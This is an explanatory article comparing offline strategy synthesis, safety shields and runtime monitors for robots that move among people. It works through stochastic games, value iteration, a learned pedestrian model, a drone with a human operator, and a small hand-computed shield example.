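# Synthesising strategies with guarantees among humans, compared with shields and runtime monitors

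## What problem do the three approaches solve?

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. One use in robotics is to prove what a robot will or will not do near people. Three of these methods help ensure that a robot behaves as required around people, but they act at different points. Offline synthesis computes a robot's complete behaviour before it runs. A shield blocks the unsafe actions of a robot that learns. A runtime monitor observes a running robot and raises an alarm when a requirement fails or is about to fail.

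*Model Checking For Safe Navigation Among Humans* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2018) uses a grid of cells to model a robot crossing a pavement while a person walks along it. The person follows the pavement, steers round obstacles and collects litter. The robot can turn on the spot or move one cell forward, and the two crash if they occupy the same cell. The robot should reach the far side without a crash, and preferably soon, which is difficult because it controls only its own moves.

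Letting the robot cross many times and counting the crashes can build confidence in it, but gives only a statistical bound on the risk. If it makes 1,000 crossings without a crash, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the risk per crossing is below about 0.3 per cent. A robot that crosses a hundred times a day could still hit someone twice a week. Even that bound holds only if future pedestrians behave like those in the trial. Junges and colleagues add that physical trials are expensive and may endanger people. Simulation removes the danger and allows more runs. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2020) says that test-based methods can handle the most complex and realistic systems but give no formal guarantee.

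Another idea is to let the robot learn caution. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually learns a policy, a rule of behaviour that collects as much reward as possible on average. The designer can subtract points for every crash, but the best policy may still risk a crash if the expected gain is larger than the expected penalty. Suppose the agent loses 1 point per step and 100 per crash, and driving through a gap close to the pedestrian saves five steps at a 2 per cent risk of collision. The gap saves 5 points and loses 2 on average, so the best policy takes it. If the penalty is raised to 1,000, the best policy avoids that gap but still takes an equally short one with a risk of 0.4 per cent. The agent may also crash while it explores, before it has learned to avoid crashes.

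In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated drone to deliver a parcel among buildings in gusty wind, with a reward that punished collisions. Without further protection, the drone learned to take the shortest and narrowest route, which carried a relatively high risk of hitting a wall. A better-tuned reward might have avoided this, but Junges and colleagues warn that designers tend to tune rewards to one environment and that the tuning can cause side effects or hide bugs.

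### Describing the robot and the person

A proof about the crossing needs a description that a computer can search exhaustively. The description is made up of states. Each state records everything that affects what can happen next: where the robot and the person are, which way each faces, which pieces of litter remain and whose turn it is to move. An action is a choice open to the robot in a state. A strategy is a rule that assigns an action to each history, meaning the sequence of states and actions so far.

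In a Markov decision process (MDP), one player chooses actions, and each action leads to a next state at random. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) gives the example of a robot on a six-cell grid that chooses to go east. It moves with probability 0.6 and stays where it is with probability 0.4. An MDP has a finite set $S$ of states with a starting state $\bar{s}$, a finite set $A$ of actions, and a transition function $\delta$. For a state $s$ and an action $a$ available there, $\delta(s,a)(s')$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$. A labelling $L$ lists the basic facts that hold in each state, such as *crash* or *goal*.

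A strategy $\sigma$ maps every finite history $s_0 a_0 s_1 a_1 \dots s_n$ to a probability distribution over the actions available in $s_n$, so the robot can remember everything that has happened and choose actions at random. Simple tasks need neither memory nor randomness. For example, one fixed action per state is enough to maximise the probability of reaching a target. Once the strategy is fixed, only chance determines what happens, so every event, including a crash, has a definite probability.

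A stochastic game adds a second player. The states fall into two separate sets, $S_1$ and $S_2$. The robot chooses in the states of $S_1$, the other player chooses in those of $S_2$, and after either choice chance picks the next state as before. An MDP is the special case in which the second player has no states of its own. Each player now has a strategy, $\sigma_1$ for the robot and $\sigma_2$ for its opponent, and a guarantee takes the form "there is a $\sigma_1$ such that, for every $\sigma_2$, the requirement holds". The best probability that the robot can secure is

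$$\max_{\sigma_1}\;\min_{\sigma_2}\;\mathrm{Prob}^{\sigma_1,\sigma_2}(\text{reach the goal without a crash}).$$

The human model, the formal description of what the person may do, can treat behaviour as chance or as unknown. Suppose the pedestrian swerved into the robot's path to pick up litter in 5 per cent of recorded walks. If the model treats the swerve as chance, crossing in front of her carries a 5 per cent risk. If the model treats it as unknown, the second player chooses whether she swerves, and a guarantee has to hold even if she does so every time. Unknown means that no probability is available, not that the probability is 50 per cent, so the proof has to cover every possible probability.

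Junges and colleagues combine the two. They use likelihoods where their behaviour model, learned from data on human walking, supplies them. They leave the choice open where the data never covered a situation, or where two obstacles are equally close and the model predicts a different reaction to each.

Whether a designer models the wind as chance or as an opponent can change where a drone may fly, as an example from Könighofer and colleagues shows. In one cell beside two buildings, flying east always ends in a wall, while flying north succeeds unless the wind pushes the drone sideways. If the wind is modelled as chance, the risk in that cell is the probability of such a push, which the designer may accept. An opponent could always push the drone, so no action there would be safe and the drone must never enter the cell. Treating everything as unknown can therefore rule out behaviour that would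 nearly always be harmless. The guarantee depends on probability estimates if everything is treated as chance, and these are much harder to make for people than for wind.

### Bystander, operator, collaborator

*Evaluation Methods for Human-System Performance of Intelligent Systems* (Scholtz, 2002) distinguishes five roles that people take towards robots: supervisor, operator, mechanic, teammate and bystander. Three of these matter most for guarantees, because each puts the human in a different place in the model.

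A bystander, such as the pedestrian on the pavement, shares the robot's space without explicitly interacting with it, and her moves are part of the environment. An operator influences what the robot does by adjusting its behaviour or steering it remotely. Kwiatkowska and colleagues model a case in which the human chooses the robot's direction, east or west, and the robot chooses its speed, slow or fast. Because the human has part of the control, one can ask what the robot can ensure whatever the human commands, and what the human can ensure whatever the robot does.

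A collaborator, whom Scholtz calls a teammate, works with the robot on a task, and the requirement includes the human's own needs. In *Toward Achieving Formal Guarantees for Human-Aware Controllers in Human-Robot Interactions*, Schlossman, Kim and colleagues (2019) synthesised a controller for a robot that brings work to a person and takes it away again. The controller had to raise the worker's productivity without causing stress through a growing backlog, a requirement that goes beyond avoiding collisions.

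The role does not determine which human model to use. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) reports that researchers have modelled people as adversaries, collaborators and agents with uncertain behaviour. Modelling a pedestrian as an adversary covers every move the pedestrian could make, without assuming that they want a collision.

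### What the robot must do, and how to write it down

A safety requirement can be absolute, ruling out a bad event entirely (no crash, whatever the person does), or probabilistic, limiting the chance of one (a crash with probability at most 1 per cent, perhaps within a fixed number of steps). A performance requirement is about completing the task, such as reaching the goal, reaching it within 30 steps, or reaching it with low expected use of time or energy.

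Staying safe and completing the task conflict with each other. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give the example of a car merging onto a motorway. The safest course is to wait until no other vehicle is near, but on a busy road that means waiting indefinitely. On the pavement, even waiting is not quite safe, because the person may walk into the robot's cell.

Safety and liveness properties also differ in what it takes to show that one has failed. "The robot never crashes" is a safety property. If a film of the robot shows a crash, the claim is false, and nothing that happens later can change that. "The robot eventually reaches the goal" is a liveness property. A film of the robot going round in circles does not refute it, however long the film is, because the robot may still arrive later. This is the standard distinction in the field. A violation of a safety property always shows in some finite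 run, as Könighofer and colleagues explain, whereas no finite run is enough to show that a liveness property has been violated.

"Reach the goal" is a liveness property, but adding a deadline makes it a safety property. If the goal hasn't been reached after 30 minutes, "reach the goal within 30 minutes" has visibly failed, though in ordinary speech this is a requirement about performance. The distinction matters for shields and monitors because they have only the finite past to go on when they act. A single crash violates "never crash", but it is compatible with a probabilistic requirement such as "crash in at most one crossing in a hundred". Checking the probabilistic requirement takes either statistics over many runs or a model.

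Temporal logic is a notation that makes such sentences precise enough for a computer. It starts from basic facts that are true or false in each state, here *crash* and *goal*, and adds operators for time. $\mathsf{G}$ means "always", $\mathsf{F}$ means "at some point", $\mathsf{U}$ means "until" and $\neg$ means "not". Take the sentence "the robot never crashes into the person". It becomes

$$\mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{crash}.$$

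The sentence "with probability at least 0.99, the robot reaches the goal and does not crash on the way" becomes

$$\mathsf{P}_{\geq 0.99}\,[\,\neg\mathit{crash}\;\mathsf{U}\;\mathit{goal}\,].$$

Replacing $\mathsf{U}$ with $\mathsf{U}^{\leq 30}$ adds a deadline of 30 steps, and a similar operator bounds expected cost. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe two problems that the same formula can define for an MDP. Verification means checking whether the formula holds under every strategy, while synthesis means finding one strategy under which it holds.

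The guarantee covers only the formula, which may be weaker than its author intended. The second formula above, for example, permits a crash immediately after the robot reaches the goal. The order of symbols also matters. In a worked example by Tumova and colleagues, a robot must keep off an epoxy floor, but the formula contains $\neg\mathsf{G}\,\mathit{epoxy}$, "not always on the epoxy", which a robot satisfies by stepping off the epoxy once. It should contain $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{epoxy}$, "never on the epoxy".

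### Three places to put the guarantee

In offline synthesis, a program takes the model and the specification before the robot moves and searches for a strategy that meets the specification whatever the person does, within the limits of the human model. If it finds one, the strategy dictates every action the robot takes, so it can cover both safety and performance. If no such strategy exists, the designer learns this before anyone is at risk. However, the model has to contain everything relevant to the task: the robot, the person, the surroundings and the goal. Kress-Gazit and colleagues judge that, of the approaches they compare, synthesis needs the most computation and the coarsest simplification of reality.

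A shield enforces only safety and leaves the task to a learning agent. Engineers usually compute it in advance from a model and a safety specification, and it acts at every step, both during and after training. It either offers the agent only safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one, and the agent chooses freely among the safe actions. Because the model only has to cover safety, it can be smaller. Könighofer and colleagues note that a drone's shield can ignore the temperature and even the location of the target. The shield must still account for other aircraft, and a shield for the pavement robot needs a human model, just as synthesis does.

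While the robot runs, a runtime monitor compares its observations with the specification and reports whether the requirement holds, is broken or is at risk. It leaves the design unchanged, so it works with any robot, whether an engineer programmed the behaviour, a synthesis tool computed it or the robot learned it. Kress-Gazit and colleagues call it the most lightweight way to bring formal methods into a design. A monitor needs only the specification and adequate observations to detect a violation, but it also needs some means of prediction to warn of one in advance. It does not prevent violations unless somebody connects its alarm to a response, such as a shutdown or a simple, trusted fallback controller that takes over from the main one.

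| Approach | When it computes | What it controls | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline synthesis | Before the robot runs | Every action | A model of the robot, the person and the task, and the full specification |
| Shield | Usually before the run, followed by a check at every step | Unsafe actions only | The safety-relevant part of the model, including the person; the safety specification; the current state |
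| Runtime monitor | During the run | Nothing, unless an alarm triggers a fallback controller | The specification and observations of the running system; for early warnings, a means of prediction |

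## How is a strategy computed in advance when a human is in the model?

Engineers can usually model a robot from its design, but they have no such design for a pedestrian. Junges and colleagues therefore start with recordings of people walking and turn them, step by step, into a stochastic game that a computer can solve. The final guarantee depends on every assumption made in those steps.

### From recorded walks to probabilities

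The recordings come from experiments in which people carried out tasks in a virtual environment. The model must include the probability that a walker bears left, goes straight or bears right in each situation. Counting how often people did each is not enough, because no experiment covers every situation. If the nearest obstacle, the nearest piece of litter and the next point on the path can each be in any of 121 positions relative to the walker, there are $121^3$ combinations, or more than 1.7 million.

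Junges and colleagues get around this with a method from Rothkopf and Ballard, who in 2013 treated walking as three small tasks, one each for the path, the obstacles and the litter. Each task has 121 situations, so there are 363 in total. Each task also has a table of scores. For each distance and direction of the nearest obstacle, for example, the avoidance table holds separate scores for bearing left, going straight and bearing right.

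Inverse reinforcement learning then estimates how much the walker cares about each task by looking for a reward that would explain the recorded behaviour. Here the result is three weights, one for each task, and the walker's movements depend heavily on them. When Rothkopf and Ballard rewarded a simulated walker only for picking things up, it left the path and walked through obstacles. When they rewarded it only for avoiding obstacles, it wandered into the corners.

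The overall score of a movement is the weighted sum of its three scores. Suppose going straight scores 0.8 for avoiding obstacles, 1.0 for following the path and 1.5 for collecting litter, and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Then the overall score for going straight is $0.5\times0.8+0.3\times1.0+0.2\times1.5=1.0$. Suppose also that the overall scores are 0.9 for bearing left and 0.5 for bearing right.

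If people always chose the movement with the highest score, this walker would certainly go straight. Real people vary, so the next step turns scores into probabilities with a softmax function. If $q_i$ is the score of movement $i$, its probability is

$$\mathrm{softmax}_\tau(q)_i=\frac{e^{q_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{q_j/\tau}},\qquad \tau>0.$$

When the temperature $\tau$ is close to zero, nearly all the probability goes to the best-scoring movement, and when it is high, the movements become almost equally likely. A movement that would take the walker off the grid gets a score of minus infinity, so its probability is zero.

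Junges and colleagues tried several temperatures, including 0.05 and 0.5. At 0.05, the walker above has an 88 per cent chance of going straight, a 12 per cent chance of bearing left and about a 1 in 25,000 chance of bearing right. At 0.5, the chances are 46, 37 and 17 per cent. If the robot is waiting on her right, a turn towards it is therefore very rare at the lower temperature but happens about one time in six at the higher. The model has to use the same temperature for every person and every situation.

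### Gaps in the data stay open

Junges and colleagues assume that, for each task, only the nearest relevant object affects the walker's scores. They call this a rather strong assumption but accept it because it reduces the number of quantities that the learning method has to estimate. However, it doesn't determine which object counts when a bin and a lamp post are equally near, and the tables give different probabilities depending on which one the walker steers by.

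Each set of probabilities becomes a separate action in the human's own MDP, and the model contains no probability for which action she takes. Picking one set or averaging the two would be a guess. If two obstacles tie and two pieces of litter also tie, the four combinations give four actions. Situations missing from the data can also lead to several sets of probabilities.

A state of this MDP consists of the walker's cell, which of eight directions she faces, and which objects remain. In each move she advances one cell in the direction she faces and then turns 45 degrees or keeps her heading. Litter disappears from the model when she collects it, and waypoints and obstacles disappear after she passes over them.

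The robot also has an MDP, and combining it with the human's MDP gives the stochastic game. The robot chooses its own moves, and the second player makes the choices that the human model leaves open. The players take turns, although a real robot and person move at the same time. Junges and colleagues call this simplification pessimistic because it gives the second player more freedom than simultaneous movement would. The robot moves first in each round so that it cannot exploit knowledge of the person's next step.

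The designer must also decide whether the modelled person reacts to the robot. If she ignores it, the strategy cannot rely on her stepping aside. If she treats it as another obstacle, the strategy can use her tendency to avoid it, but this assumes that she reacts to a moving robot as she would to a stationary object.

### Solving the game

A model checker is a program that checks whether a formula holds in a model. For games, Junges and colleagues used PRISM-games, an extension of the model checker PRISM that can also compute strategies. Its central method is value iteration, which assigns each state a number and improves it round by round. *Stochastic Games for Interactive Manipulation Domains* (Muvvala, Wells and colleagues, 2024) describes the version for games in which the robot's goal is to reach a target.

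Let $V_k(s)$ be the highest probability of reaching the goal without a crash that the robot can secure from state $s$ within $k$ moves, counting the moves of both players. At the start, $V_0$ is 1 in goal states and 0 everywhere else. Goal states keep the value 1 and crash states keep the value 0. For all other states, each round applies

$$V_{k+1}(s)=\begin{cases}\displaystyle\max_{a}\sum_{s'}\delta(s,a)(s')\,V_k(s') & \text{if the robot moves in } s,\\[2ex]\displaystyle\min_{a}\sum_{s'}\delta(s,a)(s')\,V_k(s') & \text{if the human moves in } s.\end{cases}$$

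The sum averages over the random outcomes. The robot then picks the action with the highest average, and the second player picks the one with the lowest.

Take the walker between the bin and the lamp post. After her move she will be heading left, straight on or right, and the previous round gave the resulting states the values 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40. The last is low because it brings her into the robot's path. If she steers by the bin, the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If she steers by the lamp post, they are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The two averages are

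$$\begin{aligned}\text{bin:}\quad & 0.7\times0.95+0.2\times0.90+0.1\times0.40=0.885,\\ \text{lamp post:}\quad & 0.1\times0.95+0.3\times0.90+0.6\times0.40=0.605.\end{aligned}$$

The new value of the state is the smaller number, 0.605.

The next round uses this value to compute the value of the robot's preceding state. Suppose that driving forward leads to the state just computed, while turning on the spot leads to one worth 0.70. The robot turns because 0.70 is the higher value. If the designer had assumed that the bin and the lamp post were equally likely to guide her, driving forward would have looked better, at 0.745. But if she always steered by the lamp post, the true chance of success would be only 0.605. Leaving her choice open produces a lower estimate, 0.70, but one that holds whichever object she steers by.

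The computation stops after $k$ rounds if the goal has a deadline of $k$ moves, and otherwise when the numbers stop changing. PRISM-games first finds the states from which success is certain or impossible, so it only has to do the arithmetic for the rest. To obtain the strategy, the program records the action that achieved the maximum in each of the robot's states. For a goal without a deadline, the strategy is a table with one action per state, where the robot looks up its next move. With a deadline, the best action may also depend on how much time is left.

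More complicated tasks require an automaton, a small machine whose state records how much of the task is done. Muvvala and colleagues give the example of a robot that must build an arch and may put the blue block on top only once both supports are standing. The program translates the formula for this task into an automaton, then attaches the automaton's state to each state of the game, which makes the game larger. Completing the task now means reaching a state in which the automaton has finished, which value iteration can handle as before.

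If the value of the starting state is at least the probability the specification requires, the model checker returns a strategy. If the specification requires 0.99 and the best value is 0.93, no strategy can meet it in this model, and the designer learns how large the shortfall is. Tumova and colleagues list several responses from the literature: revise the specification, look for the strategy that violates it least, add assumptions about the environment, or give the robot new skills. Adding assumptions is the easiest in theory, but when the environment includes a person, the guarantee then depends on her behaving as assumed.

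### The robot on the pavement

Junges and colleagues used two model checkers, PRISM-games and Storm, to analyse a series of grids. In one analysis, they examined the trade-off between safety and speed on an 8×8 grid with two obstacles, two pieces of litter and three waypoints. The robot has two objectives: to reach the other side without a crash within 10 steps, and to do so within 30 steps. It has far fewer chances to get out of the person's way in 10 steps than in 30.

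A strategy that maximises the chance of succeeding within 10 steps has a 92 per cent chance of doing so, and a 93 per cent chance of succeeding within 30. Another strategy has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding within 10 steps and a 99 per cent chance within 30. Giving up two percentage points on the short deadline therefore cuts the chance of failure on the long one from 7 per cent to 1 per cent. Failures include late arrivals as well as crashes.

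A Pareto curve runs between these strategies, made up of the combinations at which neither objective can improve without worsening the other. A robot that chose between the two strategies by tossing a coin at the start would achieve 91 and 96 per cent, and the curve may include a better combination. The model checker draws the whole curve automatically. Before choosing a strategy, the designer can then see how much saving a second would worsen the other objective, which is harder to learn from a single reward function with fixed penalties.

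These percentages come from a simplified model in which Junges and colleagues broke every tie by a rule. The person attends to the object closest to her line of sight, or to the one on her left if two are equally close. This left the second player no choices, so the game became an MDP. The 99 per cent therefore applies to a person who follows this rule, not to every way of resolving the gaps in the data.

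The full games, with the choices left open, are much harder to solve because of their size. On an 8×8 grid, the person can occupy 64 cells and face 8 ways, the robot can occupy 64 cells and face 4 ways, and either may be next to move, which makes 262,144 combinations. Seven objects, each present or gone, multiply this by $2^7$ to about 34 million, of which the game can reach about 16 million. Each further object can double the number again.

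| Grid | Obstacles, litter, waypoints | States in the game | Checking, symbolic engine | Building, explicit engine | Strategy obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 1, 1, 2 | 2.5 million | 270 seconds | 40 minutes | Yes |
| 8×8 | 2, 2, 3 | 16 million | 4,800 seconds | 20 hours | Yes |
| 11×11 | 2, 2, 3 | 74 million | 70 hours | Up to 200 hours | Yes |
| 11×11 | 4, 4, 4 | 2.7 billion | Not reported | Not reported | No |
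| 16×16 | 2, 2, 7 | 3.1 billion | Not reported | Not reported | No |

The table has two engines because PRISM-games can store a game in two ways. The explicit engine lists every state, while the symbolic engine describes sets of states with formulas. The symbolic engine built every model within 30 seconds but was slow to solve them. The explicit engine took hours to build the 8×8 games and then 300 to 2,100 seconds to check them. Only the explicit engine could output a strategy at the time, so Junges and colleagues have no strategy for the two largest games, although they say they could analyse them. They ran the experiments on a server with 48 processor cores and 192 gigabytes of memory.

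Seventy hours may be acceptable for a computation that happens once, before the robot runs. However, the model describes one pavement, with its litter and obstacles in fixed places. If somebody puts down a new bin, the designer has to generate and solve a new model. Checking a second formula on an existing model takes much less computation.

### A walker who goes in circles

Before using the human model for planning, Junges and colleagues examined it by itself. They had the simulated person cross a 20×20 grid with path-following as her only aim, and computed the probability that she would arrive. Because some choices are open, the result is a range of probabilities. She usually reached the other side at low temperatures, but at high temperatures she largely ignored the path and the probability of arriving dropped quickly.

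Even when the simulated walker did arrive, she usually needed more than 30 steps, although a straight walk across 20 cells needs only about 20. At low temperatures, most crossings were complete within 60 steps. The crossings are slow because the walker earns a reward for reaching a waypoint but loses nothing by walking in circles. According to this model, people most likely walk in wavy lines. Junges and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for straying from a line, as in earlier work by Rothkopf and Ballard, so that the reward reflects progress.

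They also found that the score tables don't account for the edge of the grid, so the person has a substantial probability of walking off it in many situations. The tables contain unexpected outliers, which produce odd behaviour in some configurations. The lowest and highest probabilities were sometimes far apart, so a conclusion could depend on how one fills the gaps in the data.

Two doubts concern the form of the model rather than its numbers. A single softmax is a crude description of how people vary, as the temperature example above suggests. The model is also memoryless, so the person's next movement depends only on the present state. A real pedestrian who has just swerved left to let the robot pass will probably keep going left, but the model records only her current position and heading. Junges and colleagues think it quite likely that their model includes behaviour that contradicts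 the original experiments' observations.

It is hard to say whether these faults make the robot too cautious or not cautious enough. A simulated walker who weaves is less predictable than a real one, which should make the robot keep its distance. But real people do things that no weighted sum of three aims would produce, such as stopping to look at the robot. The proof is sound either way, but it covers only the simulated walker. Model checking cannot show how well the result applies to people on a pavement, and the paper reports no trial with a physical robot.

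The analysis does expose the faults. Computing the arrival probabilities over all possible behaviour showed that the reward caused the wandering, which someone who had run the model only a few times might have attributed to chance.

### A drone whose operator gets tired

An operator is part of the control loop, so a model of her has to describe both where she goes and how well she works. In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators*, Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2015) considered a drone that watches a road network with six waypoints. The drone mostly flies itself. The operator steers the camera, judges the pictures and has the drone circle again if a picture is poor. At three of the waypoints, called checkpoints, she also chooses the drone's next road. Some areas are restricted because flying there is dangerous or might reveal the drone to an adversary.

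The operator's workload, skill and fatigue all affect one quantity in the model, the probability of a good picture. Her workload is low or high with equal probability. In the standard setting, a picture succeeds with probability 0.9 under low workload and 0.8 under high workload, and a more skilled operator would have higher values. After ten pictures she is tired, and both probabilities are multiplied by 0.7, giving 0.63 and 0.56. At the checkpoints she chooses each road with a fixed probability, which one might estimate from training logs. Since her behaviour is entirely probabilistic, the drone makes all the remaining choices, and the whole model is an MDP with about 60,000 states.

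Repeating a picture takes 10 time units, and travelling a stretch of road takes 60. A fresh operator gets a good picture 85 per cent of the time on average and needs 0.18 repeats per waypoint, which take about 2 time units. A tired operator succeeds 59.5 per cent of the time and needs 0.68 repeats, which take about 7 units. Both delays are small compared with travelling one unnecessary stretch of road. This fits what Feng and colleagues found when they varied the settings. The operator's habits in choosing roads shifted the trade-offs most, followed by basic accuracy and then fatigue.

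Those habits can change which plan is best. For a mission that covers three of the waypoints, the best route with a cautious operator, who always avoids restricted areas, uses 8 units of fuel. With an operator who takes the risky roads, the best route uses 5 units and passes through a restricted area. Synthesis can therefore tailor a plan to one person if the model of that person is right.

The same three-waypoint mission has a trade-off between time and visits to restricted areas. The quickest strategy averages about 400 time units and 0.75 visits. The expected number of visits can fall to zero if the mission is allowed to take at least 1,040 units, about 2.6 times as long.

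Assuming fixed probabilities for the operator's choices is a strong simplification, since she may redirect the drone for reasons nobody foresaw. In a second version, Feng and colleagues left her choice of road open and turned the MDP into a stochastic game with her as the second player. If she keeps full control of the checkpoints, she can work against the mission, for instance by sending the drone round the same loop forever so that it never covers all six waypoints. The game therefore includes a delegation probability, the chance that she leaves the decision at a checkpoint to the drone. This is easier to estimate from past missions than her preference for each road on each map.

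When the operator delegates nothing, the drone can guarantee an expected mission time of around 3,500 units, far longer than in the model with fixed habits. The drone and the roads are the same in both models, and most of the difference comes from what the designer assumes about the operator. More delegation shortens the guaranteed time. An intermediate assumption, that the probabilities of her choices lie within a given range, would also shorten it.

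Feng and colleagues had no behaviour data, so they chose fictional values for these numbers, in line with general trends from research on human performance. The fatigue factor, for example, resembles the findings of a study of watch-keeping tasks, in which response rates began to fall after as little as three minutes and settled at 70 to 80 per cent of their initial level. The journal version, *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2016), uses the same approach and drone mission.

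The model code is public, so readers can inspect its assumptions line by line. In the MDP on PRISM's web page *Human-in-the-Loop UAV Mission Planning*, a tired operator under high workload takes a bad picture with the probability one would expect. In the game version on the same page, both outcomes of the corresponding line lead to a good picture, so this operator never takes a bad one. This looks like a typing error, and it may not have affected the published results. A model checker would not detect it, because the model is still consistent.

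### How large a problem can be solved now?

Later work has tried to reduce both the memory needed to store large games and the time needed to build them. Memory is a severe problem when a robot arm and a person move objects around a shared table. With 8 locations, 3 boxes can be arranged in up to $8^3=512$ ways and 5 boxes in up to 32,768, before counting the gripper's state, whose turn it is and how much of the task is done.

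Symbolic methods represent sets of states without listing each state. Each yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states the variables can distinguish, so 24 variables are enough for the 16 million states of the largest 8×8 pavement game. A decision diagram represents a set of states as a network of questions about these variables, and states that share answers share parts of the network. In *Efficient Symbolic Approaches for Quantitative Reactive Synthesis with Finite Tasks*, Muvvala and Lahijanian (2023) ran value iteration directly on such diagrams, updating whole sets of states at once.

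In tests on moving boxes, the faster of the two symbolic methods took at most a tenth as long as the explicit method. The explicit method could not go beyond 4 boxes and 8 locations, because the game alone needed more than 15 gigabytes of memory. In a harder version, where the robot also considers missed chances to cooperate with the person, the symbolic method handled 6 boxes using 49 variables and about 1.1 gigabytes.

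This speed-up may not carry over to the pavement model. The box game has no chance moves, because the person is modelled as an adversary and the robot's actions as reliable. Decision diagrams stay small when a model is regular, and the data on human walking made the pavement model irregular. Junges and colleagues report that the many different probabilities inflated their symbolic representation and made the standard techniques for merging similar states ineffective. Their model files had up to 100,000 lines, compared with about 1,000 for typical examples. They propose smoothing the learned model before model checking. That would make the computation easier, but the smoothed model would need its own check against the data.

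In 2024, Muvvala and colleagues reintroduced probability into the model. Their robot arm may fail to grasp a block (10 per cent of the time in one example), and the person may move objects to pursue her own aims. Building the model took longer than solving it, so they wrote a program that builds the game outside PRISM-games and loads the result into it. This was about a hundred times faster than building the game within PRISM-games, which failed beyond 3 objects and 8 locations.

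Muvvala and colleagues tested two limits on the person's interference. Under the first, she may make one move for each move of the robot. She can then undo everything it does, so the robot cannot guarantee that it will finish. Under the second, there is a 5 per cent chance at every state that she stops intervening for good, which allows the robot to finish eventually. Earlier work had set a fixed maximum, such as 30 interventions. Muvvala and colleagues point out that a robot with that assumption would plan as if the person would stop after the thirtieth intervention, even though 30 interventions suggest that another is likely.

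The largest game in the paper's tables has 5 objects, 9 locations and 2.3 million states. An ordinary desktop computer with 32 gigabytes of memory built it in 90 seconds and solved it in 678 seconds. The program that builds the game ran out of memory when a tenth location was added. In another experiment, a robot played noughts and crosses against a person, and either player's marker might land in a neighbouring cell. When the robot played to win, it started in the middle and later preferred crowded parts of the board, where a misplaced marker had fewer empty cells to land in.

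The smallest pavement game in 2018 had 2.5 million states. The explicit engine took about 40 minutes to build it and 300 seconds to solve it, on a much larger machine. The models differ, so the times are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the gain is in building the game; solving a stochastic game of this size still takes minutes.

Some methods solve MDPs in time that grows polynomially with the size of the model. Nobody knows such a method for stochastic games in general, and nobody has proved that there is none. In practice, the large number of states is the first obstacle for both MDPs and games.

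In their 2026 survey, Tumova and colleagues still call scalability a great challenge, especially for models with moves that are not all deterministic, which include any model with an unpredictable person in it. The formula adds to the computation because the automaton it is translated into can grow exponentially with the formula's length. When the model contains chance or an opponent, some formulas need an automaton that grows doubly exponentially. Restricting the formulas to simpler kinds avoids part of this growth. Other methods plan only a limited distance ahead and then plan again, or search a sample of the possibilities instead of all of them. These methods can handle larger problems, but they often lose completeness, the guarantee of finding a strategy whenever one exists. Without that guarantee, a designer who gets no strategy cannot conclude that the task is impossible.

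## How does a shield work, and what does it leave to the learner?

In the pavement example, synthesis fixes the robot's every move in advance. A shield comes from the same kind of game, but it only lists, for each state, the actions after which the robot can still avoid a crash whatever the person does. A learning agent may take any of them. Bloem and others proposed shields in 2015 for conventional control systems, and Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) adapted them to learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*.

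### Working backwards from a crash

An alley of four cells is small enough to compute a shield by hand. The cells lie in a row, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, with a wall at each end. The robot can enter a doorway beside cell 3, but the person never does. In each round the robot moves first and the person second, and each can move to a neighbouring cell or stay put. They crash if they are ever in the same cell. The model contains no probabilities, so the person may make any allowed move in any round.

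This is a safety game, a two-player game that the robot wins if it never enters an unsafe state. The unsafe states here are the crashes. Other states are dangerous, which means that no crash has happened yet but the person can force one. To find them, a program starts from the set $U$ of unsafe states and works backwards. Let $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$ be the set of states that can follow when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the person replies. Then

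$$D_0=U,\qquad D_{i+1}=D_i\cup\{\,s\in S \mid \mathrm{Post}(s,a)\cap D_i\neq\emptyset\ \text{ for every action } a \text{ available in } s\,\}.$$

Each round adds the states in which every action might lead into the set found so far. The set can only grow and the number of states is finite, so eventually a round adds nothing. The computation has then reached its fixed point, $D$. The remaining states, $W=S\setminus D$, form the winning region, and in each of them the shield allows

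$$\mathrm{allowed}(s)=\{\,a \mid \mathrm{Post}(s,a)\subseteq W\,\}.$$

The alley has 20 states, including four crashes. Round 1 rules out the two states in which the robot is against a wall and the person is in the next cell. Round 2 rules out three more, such as the robot in cell 2 with the person in cell 3. If the robot stays or moves right, it may crash at once, and if it moves left, it may end up in a state that round 1 ruled out. Round 3 rules out two more states and round 4 rules out none, which leaves nine safe states.

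| Robot's position | Person in cell 1 | Person in cell 2 | Person in cell 3 | Person in cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | Crash | Dangerous (round 1) | Dangerous (round 2) | Dangerous (round 3) |
| Cell 2 | Allowed: right | Crash | Dangerous (round 2) | Dangerous (round 3) |
| Cell 3 | Allowed: stay, doorway | Allowed: doorway | Crash | Allowed: doorway |
| Cell 4 | Allowed: left | Dangerous (round 2) | Dangerous (round 1) | Crash |
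| Doorway | Allowed: stay, leave | Allowed: stay | Allowed: stay | Allowed: stay |

The guarantee follows from the construction. In every state of the winning region, some action keeps the robot inside the region whatever the person does, because otherwise the computation would have added that state to $D$. The robot can therefore keep choosing such actions forever. If the computation added a state to $D$ in round $i$, the person can force a crash from that state within $i$ moves.

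The shield has to block more than the actions that might cause a crash in the same round. Suppose the robot is in cell 3 and the person is in cell 1. If the robot moves right to cell 4, it gets further from her, but she can follow and trap it against the wall. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same point with a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge.

The model treats the person as an opponent, so cell 1 is dangerous wherever she stands. A robot therefore cannot deliver a parcel to cell 1 while anyone is in the alley.

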